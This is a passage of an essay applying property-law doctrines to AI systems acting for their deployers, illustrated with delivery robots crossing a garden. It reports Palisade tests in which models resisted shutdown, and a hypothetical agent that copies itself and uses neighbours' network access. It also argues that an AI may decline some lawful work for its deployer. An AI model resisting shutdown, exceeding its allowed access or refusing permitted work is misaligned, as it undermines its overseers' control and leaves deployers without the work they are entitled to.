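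The Supreme Court reversed the order and left the neighbours to seek damages. It held that courts may consider *relative hardship*, meaning how much removal would hurt one side compared with how much it would help the other. A court may refuse to order removal when the cost would be a grave hardship, provided the encroachment is slight and unintentional, does not affect the neighbour's use of the land, and causes small damage that money can fairly cover. The court found no evidence that the company had acted in bad faith. Its workers had moved the concrete forms after the neighbours complained.

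The court took a different view of someone who deliberately takes another person's land, writing that equity "may well require its restoration" regardless of the expense. This was an aside, because the case did not involve a deliberate taking, and "may well" leaves some room for exceptions. US Legal Forms' *Intent, Willfulness, or Knowledge of Encroachment; Effect of Notice or Warning* is firmer, giving the general American rule that courts will ordinarily order the removal of a wilful encroachment whatever the hardship. It gives the example of owners who repaved a driveway and built a fence during a boundary dispute, and had to remove the fence and the encroaching part of the driveway.

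An AI could adopt much the same distinction. Suppose the company paved the robots' path and the roots of the householder's apple tree have since grown around the edge of the paving. If digging up the paving would kill the tree, that counts against doing so, however the paving got there. The cost to the company deserves some weight if the company relied on a bad map, but very little if a manager knew the map was wrong and ordered the paving anyway. Otherwise, an encroacher could protect its position by building something expensive.

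The AI or the company should also ask the householder before anyone starts repairs. A robot sent to re-lay the turf without permission would be encroaching again. The householder may prefer money to new grass, or may want the robots to keep using the path because they bring the shopping.

Asking does not oblige the company to do whatever the householder demands. In *Golden Press*, the neighbours refused to let the company onto their land to chip off the footings, and insisted that it work from its own side, even if that meant tearing down the wall. The court did not want to become "a party to extortion". A householder who lost a strip of lawn can fairly expect the strip back and the profit made from it, but not the closure of the depot.

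### Deleting models built on wrongly obtained data

Regulators have already applied disgorgement to AI systems, though companies, not the systems, committed the wrongs. The US Federal Trade Commission has several times ordered companies to delete models they had trained on wrongly obtained data, a remedy lawyers call *algorithmic disgorgement*. According to Mintz (2024), the first order, in 2019, required the consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete any algorithms that originated "in whole or in part" from data it had illegally collected from Facebook users.

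The next case concerned Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about its facial recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete those photos and, within ninety days, any models it had developed with illegally collected user data. FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra, quoted by World Privacy Forum, said the order made Everalbum "forfeit the fruits of its deception". He noted that earlier settlements had let companies keep technology that got much of its value from illegally collected data.

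Christina Lee (2025), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, counts at least nine more FTC settlements of this kind after Cambridge Analytica. She traces the remedy to the principle that no one may profit from their own wrong, but thinks it often fails to serve that principle. One company may train a model that several others build into their products, so deleting it can burden people who did nothing wrong while barely affecting the wrongdoer. She also observes that a company's gain can be measured against the model it could have built without the wrong, rather than against having no model. A company that obtained 1% of its training photos wrongly might have built nearly the same model without them, so deleting the whole model could take away much more than the company gained. Retraining without those photos would come closer to disgorgement, as long as the company also gave up whatever it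 had earned in the meantime.

The FTC has become less willing to use the remedy. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the federal government told the agency to review past orders and, where appropriate, set aside those that unduly burden AI innovation. Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the FTC set aside an order against Rytr, whose software could write fake customer reviews. The order had not required Rytr to delete a model, but the decision suggests how the agency now thinks about such burdens. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador said people view deletion as one of "the more extreme measures", though he added that all options were still available.

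On the same day, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid that required neither deletion nor payment. OkCupid had given nearly three million users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014, contrary to its privacy policy. Clarifai, which the FTC did not accuse of wrongdoing, deleted the photos and the models trained on them anyway, and certified this in April 2026. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) notes that the company did not say how long the models had been in use.

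Deleting a model ends its use but does not return what anyone earned from it beforehand. In the formula, this is like declining the right while keeping b. When the chance of detection is low, as it may well be for data that changes hands privately, a company could expect to profit overall from years of use, even if it had to delete everything at the end.

### When the deployer wants to use the right

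The company may hear all this from its AI and still want the path. Only the company can release the easement. If the AI wrote to the householder promising that the robots would never cross again, it would be giving away a right that belongs to the company. The AI would probably have no authority to bind the company, and the householder might rely on the letter to build a wall and then have to take it down.

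The AI can advise the company that the right grew out of crossings nobody agreed to, that going by road would cost about £730 a year, and that the company could release the path, pay for it, or ask the householder what they would prefer. A manager who had assumed that the path was always part of the depot might well decide differently after hearing this. If the company considers the advice and still keeps the path, it has made a lawful choice about its own property.

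The AI may still decline to help with the application to register the right, as long as it says so early enough for the company to find a solicitor. It is less clear whether it should decline everyday routing. The crossings are now lawful and do the householder little harm, so an AI that has given its advice could reasonably carry on if the company insists. If it refuses, it should tell the company, so that someone can install other software. Sending the robots round by the road while reporting that the path was blocked would deceive the company.

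The AI should be equally honest about the route logs. Deleting them to defeat the company's claim would destroy the company's records and mislead the tribunal. The AI should hand over the complete logs, including the months that show the path gradually shifting. If the householder asks when the robots first crossed the yard, the AI may refer the question to the company, but it should not give a false date.

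The company's authority is narrower in two other situations. In the twelfth year, the robots are still trespassing. Continuing to cross would be a further wrong, so the AI should refuse an instruction to do so. In the office, if reading the contracts breaches the firm's duty of confidence to its suppliers, the agent has good reason not to open the folder, even when its own manager tells it to.

Most of these conflicts would be easier to settle before the first delivery. The company could promise the householders along its routes that it will claim no right from any crossing its robots make without permission. A promise made by deed would bind the company even though the householders paid nothing. It would also remove V from the company's calculation as well as the AI's, which a refusal twenty years later cannot do. The time saved by crossing would still make encroachment worthwhile where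 objections are rare, so the company would also have to promise to pay for the crossings, perhaps at a fixed rate for each one logged.

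## Entitlements gained by another AI

A promise by the company would protect householders only from the company. Suppose that in the twenty-second year a pharmacy rents a unit inside the depot and uses another developer's AI to plan its own robots' deliveries. The AI's map shows a right of way across the corner of a yard. This AI sent no robots there during the twenty years, so the principle that no one may profit from their own wrong does not apply to it, and any reason it has to avoid the path must have a different basis.

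The easement belongs to the depot, so the pharmacy can use it only as a tenant there. A firm whose robots set out from a shop down the road would start a new trespass.

### Which AI did the encroaching

It is not always clear which AIs count as the trespasser. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib imagine a household in 2030 whose AI agent offers to speed up the internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a cluster of small open-source models. Three months later the FBI calls, because the home network has been using the neighbours' access points, including a defence contractor's. By then the small models no longer exist, and nobody can trace the agent that approved the connection.

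Arbel and colleagues distinguish two ways of identifying a culprit. *Thin* identity links an AI's action to the person or company behind it. *Thick* identity sorts the AIs themselves into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the unit that acted. To show why thick identity is needed, they imagine twins, Anna and Betty, in a world where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will happily confess to Betty's wrongs, and the only effective policy is to treat the twins as one unit.

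Suppose one program plans the robots' crossings and another, installed later, prepares the company's claim to the path. If both work to make the company's deliveries cheaper, a successful claim by either serves the goal of both. A rule that stopped only the routing program from claiming the path would change nothing, because the other program could still claim it for the company.

In the yard, thin identity is usually enough for an AI to treat the old crossings as its own. The company is still responsible for its earlier wrong after it updates the software, runs a second instance or buys a model from another developer, so each of these AIs should treat the crossings as its own. The pharmacy's AI works for someone else, so the crossings are not its wrongs, even if it is the same model as the company's. Otherwise every copy of a popular model would have to answer for what every other copy did.

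Thick identity would matter more if copies cared about one another's success. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research on whether models allow themselves to be shut down. Models that already resisted did so more when told in the prompt that the computer held their only copy, which suggests that some models care whether other copies survive. This evidence is slim, since the tests date from 2025 and did not involve property. But if the copies at the company and the pharmacy did want each other's routes to succeed, one could open a path for the other to use. Nobody can reliably read a model's goals from its internal workings, so an AI should not escape responsibility just by reporting that a different AI did the crossing. It is much easier to check who runs each AI and who gains.

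Companies could also exploit a thin notion of identity. Two delivery firms might each lease the other a unit in its depot. Each might then decline to use the paths its own robots had opened and use the other firm's instead. If they arranged this together, each should answer for both firms' crossings.

Arbel and colleagues would solve both identity problems with the "A-corp", a company that AIs run and identifiable humans own. It could act only with its own digital certificate. If an A-corp ran the robots, a crossing in the first year would still count as its own in the twentieth, even if it had replaced every AI inside it. This would settle who had crossed the yard, but not what a stranger who later benefited from the crossing should do.

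### Adding one user's years to another's

Property law can add together the years of successive users, which is called *tacking*. If the company crosses the yard for twelve years and then sells the depot, a buyer who keeps crossing needs only eight more years to gain the easement. With registered land in England, a squatter who takes over from an earlier one by sale or inheritance can add the earlier squatter's years, but one who drives the earlier squatter out has to start again. American courts also usually require a link between successive possessors, called *privity*.

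Tacking suggests a matching rule for responsibility. If the company's new routing program counts the old program's twelve years of crossings toward the twenty it needs for a claim, it should also accept that those crossings were wrongs, and it cannot blame them on a different AI.

The rule should not make every successor guilty of their predecessors' wrongs. Someone who buys the depot in the twelfth year did not commit the earlier trespasses, but trespasses for eight more years to finish what the seller began. Someone who buys it in the twenty-first year does not trespass at all. This later buyer and the pharmacy both benefit from a wrong they had no part in.

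An AI with no traceable owner would have trouble passing on the time it had spent occupying land. Fagan would let the first person to gain control of such an AI keep it. But because that person would not have received the AI from anyone, the ordinary rule on squatters would not let them add that time to their own.

### What an innocent beneficiary owes

The philosopher David Hume refused to pay a contractor who had repaired his house without his consent. If such bills were valid, he argued, tradesmen could make whatever repairs they liked to houses in Edinburgh and charge the owners. Butt, in *A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable*, accepts that nobody should be able to force a benefit on someone and then demand payment. But he thinks a person who benefits from a wrong against somebody else can still owe the victim something.

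Butt's main example involves two neighbours with untidy hedges. A woman leaves £1,000 and a note asking a gardener to cut her hedge into a peacock. Her enemy swaps the note, and the gardener cuts the hedge of the man next door instead. The man comes home delighted, because he had written to the same gardener to order the same peacock for £1,000 but forgotten to post the letter. Butt reports that audiences disagree sharply about whether he should give his neighbour the money.

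Butt argues that the man should pay because keeping the benefit is inconsistent with condemning the wrong. It would be odd to tell a child that the bully should never have thrown her ball over the fence, and then refuse to give it back. The argument relies on the beneficiary being able to help without ending up worse off than if the wrong had never happened. If the path saves the pharmacy £2 a day, the argument supports paying the householder up to £2 a day. Butt is discussing what beneficiaries should do rather than what a court should force them to do, so his argument suits an AI that advises its deployer.

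Barry and Wiens, in *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm*, deny that benefiting from a wrong is enough to create a duty to its victims. In one of their cases, Bill steals John's car and gives it to Susan, who suspects nothing. Susan must give it back. In another, a terrorist's bomb drives Bill into a café where he meets Susan, and they build a very profitable business together. Bill and Susan benefited from the bombing, but they have no special duty to its victims. Barry and Wiens argue that Susan *sustains* the wrong against John as long as she keeps something he has a justified claim to, whereas running the business does not sustain the harm to the bomb's victims.

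A sandwich shop that sells lunches to the depot's staff is in much the same position as the business partners, even if the company hired some of those staff because the path made its deliveries quick. The pharmacy is a harder case, because it sustains a wrong only if the householder still has a justified claim to a yard without robots. People who defer to current law think that claim ended after twenty years, while people who measure from baseline entitlements think it did not. They will therefore apply Barry and Wiens's test differently, so the test cannot be used to settle whether the old right is binding.

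Their account also covers benefits that come from an unjust practice rather than from one stolen object. If a law firm makes it harder for women to win promotion, men who gain from this may owe the women something, even though nobody can say which woman would have got which job. A retailer that buys cheap deliveries from a company whose robots trespass in hundreds of gardens might similarly owe the gardens' owners something, even if it cannot tell whose gardens its parcels crossed.

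Other philosophers doubt that innocent people have any such duty. Aarhus University's *New research in the Journal of Political Philosophy* describes an article in which Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen challenges the four best explanations earlier writers had given for the duty. An AI should therefore be cautious about telling the pharmacy that it owes the householder money. It can tell the pharmacy how the path came about and mention that some people in the pharmacy's position would offer to pay.

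Most of this debate concerns benefits that people cannot avoid, such as the peacock, but the pharmacy's AI could avoid its benefit by sending its robots by road. Goodin and Pasternak, in *Intending to Benefit from Wrongdoing*, argue that even people who cannot avoid a benefit are not innocent if they intend, in certain ways, to benefit from the wrong. Suppose an AI searched property records for paths in their nineteenth year of trespass and advised its clients to rent next to them. Those clients would have planned to profit from the encroachment without sending any robots into a yard, and it would be hard to call them innocent.

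### Honest buyers of stolen goods

Courts have long had to decide between an owner and an honest buyer. In English law a thief has no title to sell, so someone who pays full price for a stolen car must normally return it and try to get the money back from the seller. But if the seller obtained the car by fraud, perhaps by paying with a bad cheque, an honest buyer can keep it if they bought it before the owner cancelled the fraudulent sale. A shop that honestly accepts stolen banknotes can also keep them. Italian law generally protects someone who honestly buys goods and takes delivery of them, even if the goods were stolen.

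Under the Limitation Act 1980, the owner of stolen goods loses title six years after somebody first buys them in good faith, but can still sue the thief. English land law is more generous to wrongdoers, because a squatter can gain title by their own trespass. An AI that found this too generous could borrow the distinction between thief and honest buyer from the law of goods. It would be reluctant to rely on a right that its own deployer had gained by trespass, but would respect the same right if it were held by someone who had acquired it honestly.

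The comparison with stolen goods is imperfect, because a thief has no title to pass on, whereas the company has a valid easement after twenty years. Someone who buys the depot in the twenty-first year therefore does not need any special protection for honest buyers. The law on stolen goods is more useful for deciding how much an AI's knowledge should matter.

If Susan innocently makes plans around the stolen car, giving up its value could leave her worse off than if she had never received it. Barry and Wiens say this "change of position" can weaken or end John's claim against her. But if she suspected something was wrong with the gift, she cannot use her plans as a defence. An AI can search title records and old route maps quickly, so it may find grounds for suspicion that a busy person would miss.

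A reasonable standard is for the AI to ask about a right of way only when information it already has raises doubts. Investigating every right of way before every delivery would waste time and wrongly question many sound rights. The AI would have an obvious reason to ask about an access policy that lists "existing use" and names nobody who approved it, but usually not about a right of way on the official register.

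### When changed circumstances make a holding just

Even someone who knows that a holding began with a wrong may have good reason to accept it now. Waldron (2004), in *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis*, restates an argument he published in 1992 about land that European settlers took from Indigenous peoples. He uses an example about waterholes:

1. Several groups live on a plain with enough waterholes for everyone, and each group may fairly keep the others away from its own.
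2. Out of greed, group F forces its way into group G's waterhole and insists on sharing it. This is unjust.
3. A drought then dries up all the other waterholes in the area, including F's. Even if F had never invaded, G would now have to share.
4. F's use of the waterhole is therefore no longer unjust. The drought has *superseded* the injustice.

The argument does not depend on how much time has passed. The drought is sudden and could come a week after the invasion. For New Zealand, Waldron points to a population about twenty times larger than in 1840 and to great changes in farming and technology. He treats compensation for the original invasion as a separate question. *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution* develops this distinction, arguing that changed circumstances can end a claim to get something back but not a claim to reparation.

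Patton argues in *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession* that Waldron shows only that unjustly produced distributions of property may become just in limited circumstances. He doubts that the colonisation of Australia meets the conditions. Waldron accepts in his later reply, *Supersession*, that supersession is a matter of degree.

This argument would not help the company much. Saving two minutes on a delivery is nothing like needing water, and twenty years of crossing have not by themselves changed what anyone needs. If a landslip closed the road and the path became the only way to get medicine to forty flats, the householder might have to let the robots through. The same would be true for a firm that had never trespassed, because the reason would be the residents' need. Once the road reopened, the robots could go back to it.

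The most common objection is that supersession rewards people who commit an injustice and hold out long enough. Waldron replies that the thesis offers no reason to tolerate an injustice now, and that people should still prevent unjust acts and reverse those that have just happened. The possibility of supersession may even make this more urgent, because victims suffer further when they foresee that their claim might lapse.

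Waldron argues that once circumstances have changed, we shouldn't ignore supersession to deter other people from trying the same thing. He compares doing so to hanging an innocent man to prevent worse crimes. If justice now requires G to share the water, keeping F out as a warning to others would be a new injustice. He concludes that if letting F in leaves people with a bad incentive, we have to accept it.

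This reply is strong when people need the water, but it does not show that the company must keep its shortcut, because sending the robots by road would deny nobody anything that justice requires. The company can therefore adopt a policy of giving up paths gained by trespass, partly because of the incentives this creates, without doing what Waldron objects to. The policy would need an exception if residents depended on the path for medicine.

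### Who may rely on the change

In Waldron's view, even the invaders may share the waterhole after the drought. He also considers a harder case, in which F could have reached other waterholes if it had stayed at home, but is now too far from them because it settled beside G's. Some people say that F does not deserve to benefit from a need it created. Waldron grants this for the sake of argument, and asks about the invaders' infant children, who would die on a long walk to the next waterhole. They did nothing wrong, and their need counts even though their parents' injustice produced it.

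An AI could apply this distinction to the yard. The company may rely on a change it did not cause, such as the landslip. It should not rely on paving it laid when it knew the map was wrong, or on a dependence it created, for instance by moving to larger premises because the path was convenient. People who had no part in the trespass and honestly made plans around the path can fairly ask others to consider those plans, even if the trespass made the plans possible.

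The company might exploit this by filling its depot with innocent tenants and then arguing that nobody could close the path without hurting them. The best response is to consider the tenants and the company separately. The path could stay open for tenants who need it, while the company sends its own robots by road and pays the householder for the tenants' continuing use. If the company went bankrupt, someone else would have to bear the cost. *Benefiting from the Wrongdoing of Others* (2014) considers ways of sharing such costs, including payments from public funds, when the beneficiary's gains cannot fully compensate the victim.

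### Leaving a right alone, endorsing it, enforcing it and extending it

An AI can respect somebody else's right in several ways, and a reason for one may not support the others. It *leaves the right alone* if it does not reopen the matter. It *endorses* the right if it says that the holder deserves it. It *enforces* the right by helping the holder make other people comply, and *extends* it by helping the holder get more than the right covers.

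A garden assistant can leave the path alone and still tell the owner that the path began as a trespass. It may leave the path alone for reasons such as the law, other people's plans and the risk of a mistake, without having to defend the path's history.

An AI needs a stronger reason to enforce another AI's right than to leave it alone, because enforcing it actively helps one side. Extending the right is hardest to justify. If robots have gained the right to use a path one metre wide, an AI that helps them use two metres is helping with a new encroachment.

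### Four cases

The pharmacy's AI may normally route robots along the path. As a tenant, the pharmacy has a legal right to use it and had no part in the trespasses, so refusing would disadvantage the pharmacy for something the company did. If the AI knows the history, it should tell the pharmacy, which may prefer to use the road or offer the householder something. It should also keep the robots off any strip that the easement doesn't cover because the old route reached it too recently, even if wheel marks clearly show the route.

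Suppose the householder locks a gate across the path, and the company asks an AI that had nothing to do with the crossings to prepare its court case. Unlike the company's routing AI, this one would not be using a record of its own trespasses. It may help, as a lawyer may help a client with an unattractive but valid claim, and the householder can have an AI or a solicitor prepare the other side. It can present the company's claim without endorsing how the company gained the path, but it should refuse to hide the route logs or to claim the newest strip, because either would mislead the court.

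The case is different when the firm replaces its office agent with a model from another developer and gives the new model the old account, which can still open the supplier contracts. The new model has never read them without permission, but it works for the same firm on the same task, and its access comes entirely from its predecessor's unauthorised reading. It should treat that reading as its own and ask the administrator before opening the folder. Even if it doesn't know how the permission arose, the unexplained words "existing use" are a good reason to ask. Asking takes little effort, and nobody will lose a home or a business while the model waits for a reply.

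A family could lose much more. Suppose the company sells a plot behind the depot, a builder puts up a house there, and a family buys it. The house can be reached only by the path through the yard. When land with an easement is divided, each part can generally keep the benefit, so the family probably has a right to use the path, at least on foot. Their right to drive on it is more doubtful, because long use earns a right only to the kind of use that took place, and a car is much bigger than a delivery robot.

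An AI working for the householder should not try to stop the family from using the path. They bought the house honestly and need the path to get home, which is a much stronger reason for using it than the company's wish to save two minutes. Even if the family had learned about the trespasses from a survey and paid a lower price, they would still need a way out. The AI could help the householder ask the company for compensation, or ask the family whether they would accept a route along the fence.

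### If AIs reverse each other's gains

AIs that disagree about old boundaries could do more damage by acting on their judgements than the original encroachments did. Suppose the householder's garden AI decides that the company stole the path, and has a robot put heavy plant pots across it at night. The company's routing AI detects an obstruction on a right of way and sends its robots through the flowerbed instead. The garden AI treats this as a new encroachment and blocks the flowerbed too. Each system is trying to restore the boundary it believes in, and each gives the other a new reason to act. Human neighbours have similar quarrels, but they get tired, whereas two programs could exchange many moves in a single night.

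A wrong reversal also becomes more likely when several AIs review the same boundary. Suppose twenty AIs review a sound boundary, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to reverse it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all twenty leave the boundary alone is 0.95²⁰, about 36%. Copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes, so that chance could be higher, but a shared mistake could affect thousands of boundaries at once.

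Courts are wary of *self-help*, the legal term for people remedying such wrongs themselves. In *Burton v Winters* (1993), a neighbour's garage wall stood a few inches over the boundary of a woman's land, and a court had refused to order its removal. The English Court of Appeal held that she could not then remove it herself. It regarded self-help as suitable only for clear and simple cases or emergencies.

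An AI could follow a similar rule, under which it may act on its deployer's side of the boundary where the deployer has the right to. In the twelfth year it could close the householder's gate, because the company does not yet have an easement. In the story about the home network, a neighbour's AI could change the password on the neighbour's own access point. It should not break into the other household's router to delete the connection, even if it is right about who started it.

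In an emergency, such as a robot rolling towards a child, an AI may have to stop another AI's machine first and explain afterwards. A dispute over a path is seldom that urgent. The garden AI can save dated photographs, write to the company if its owner agrees, and help the owner ask a solicitor whether the path is lawful. If it is, the pots will have to stay off it.
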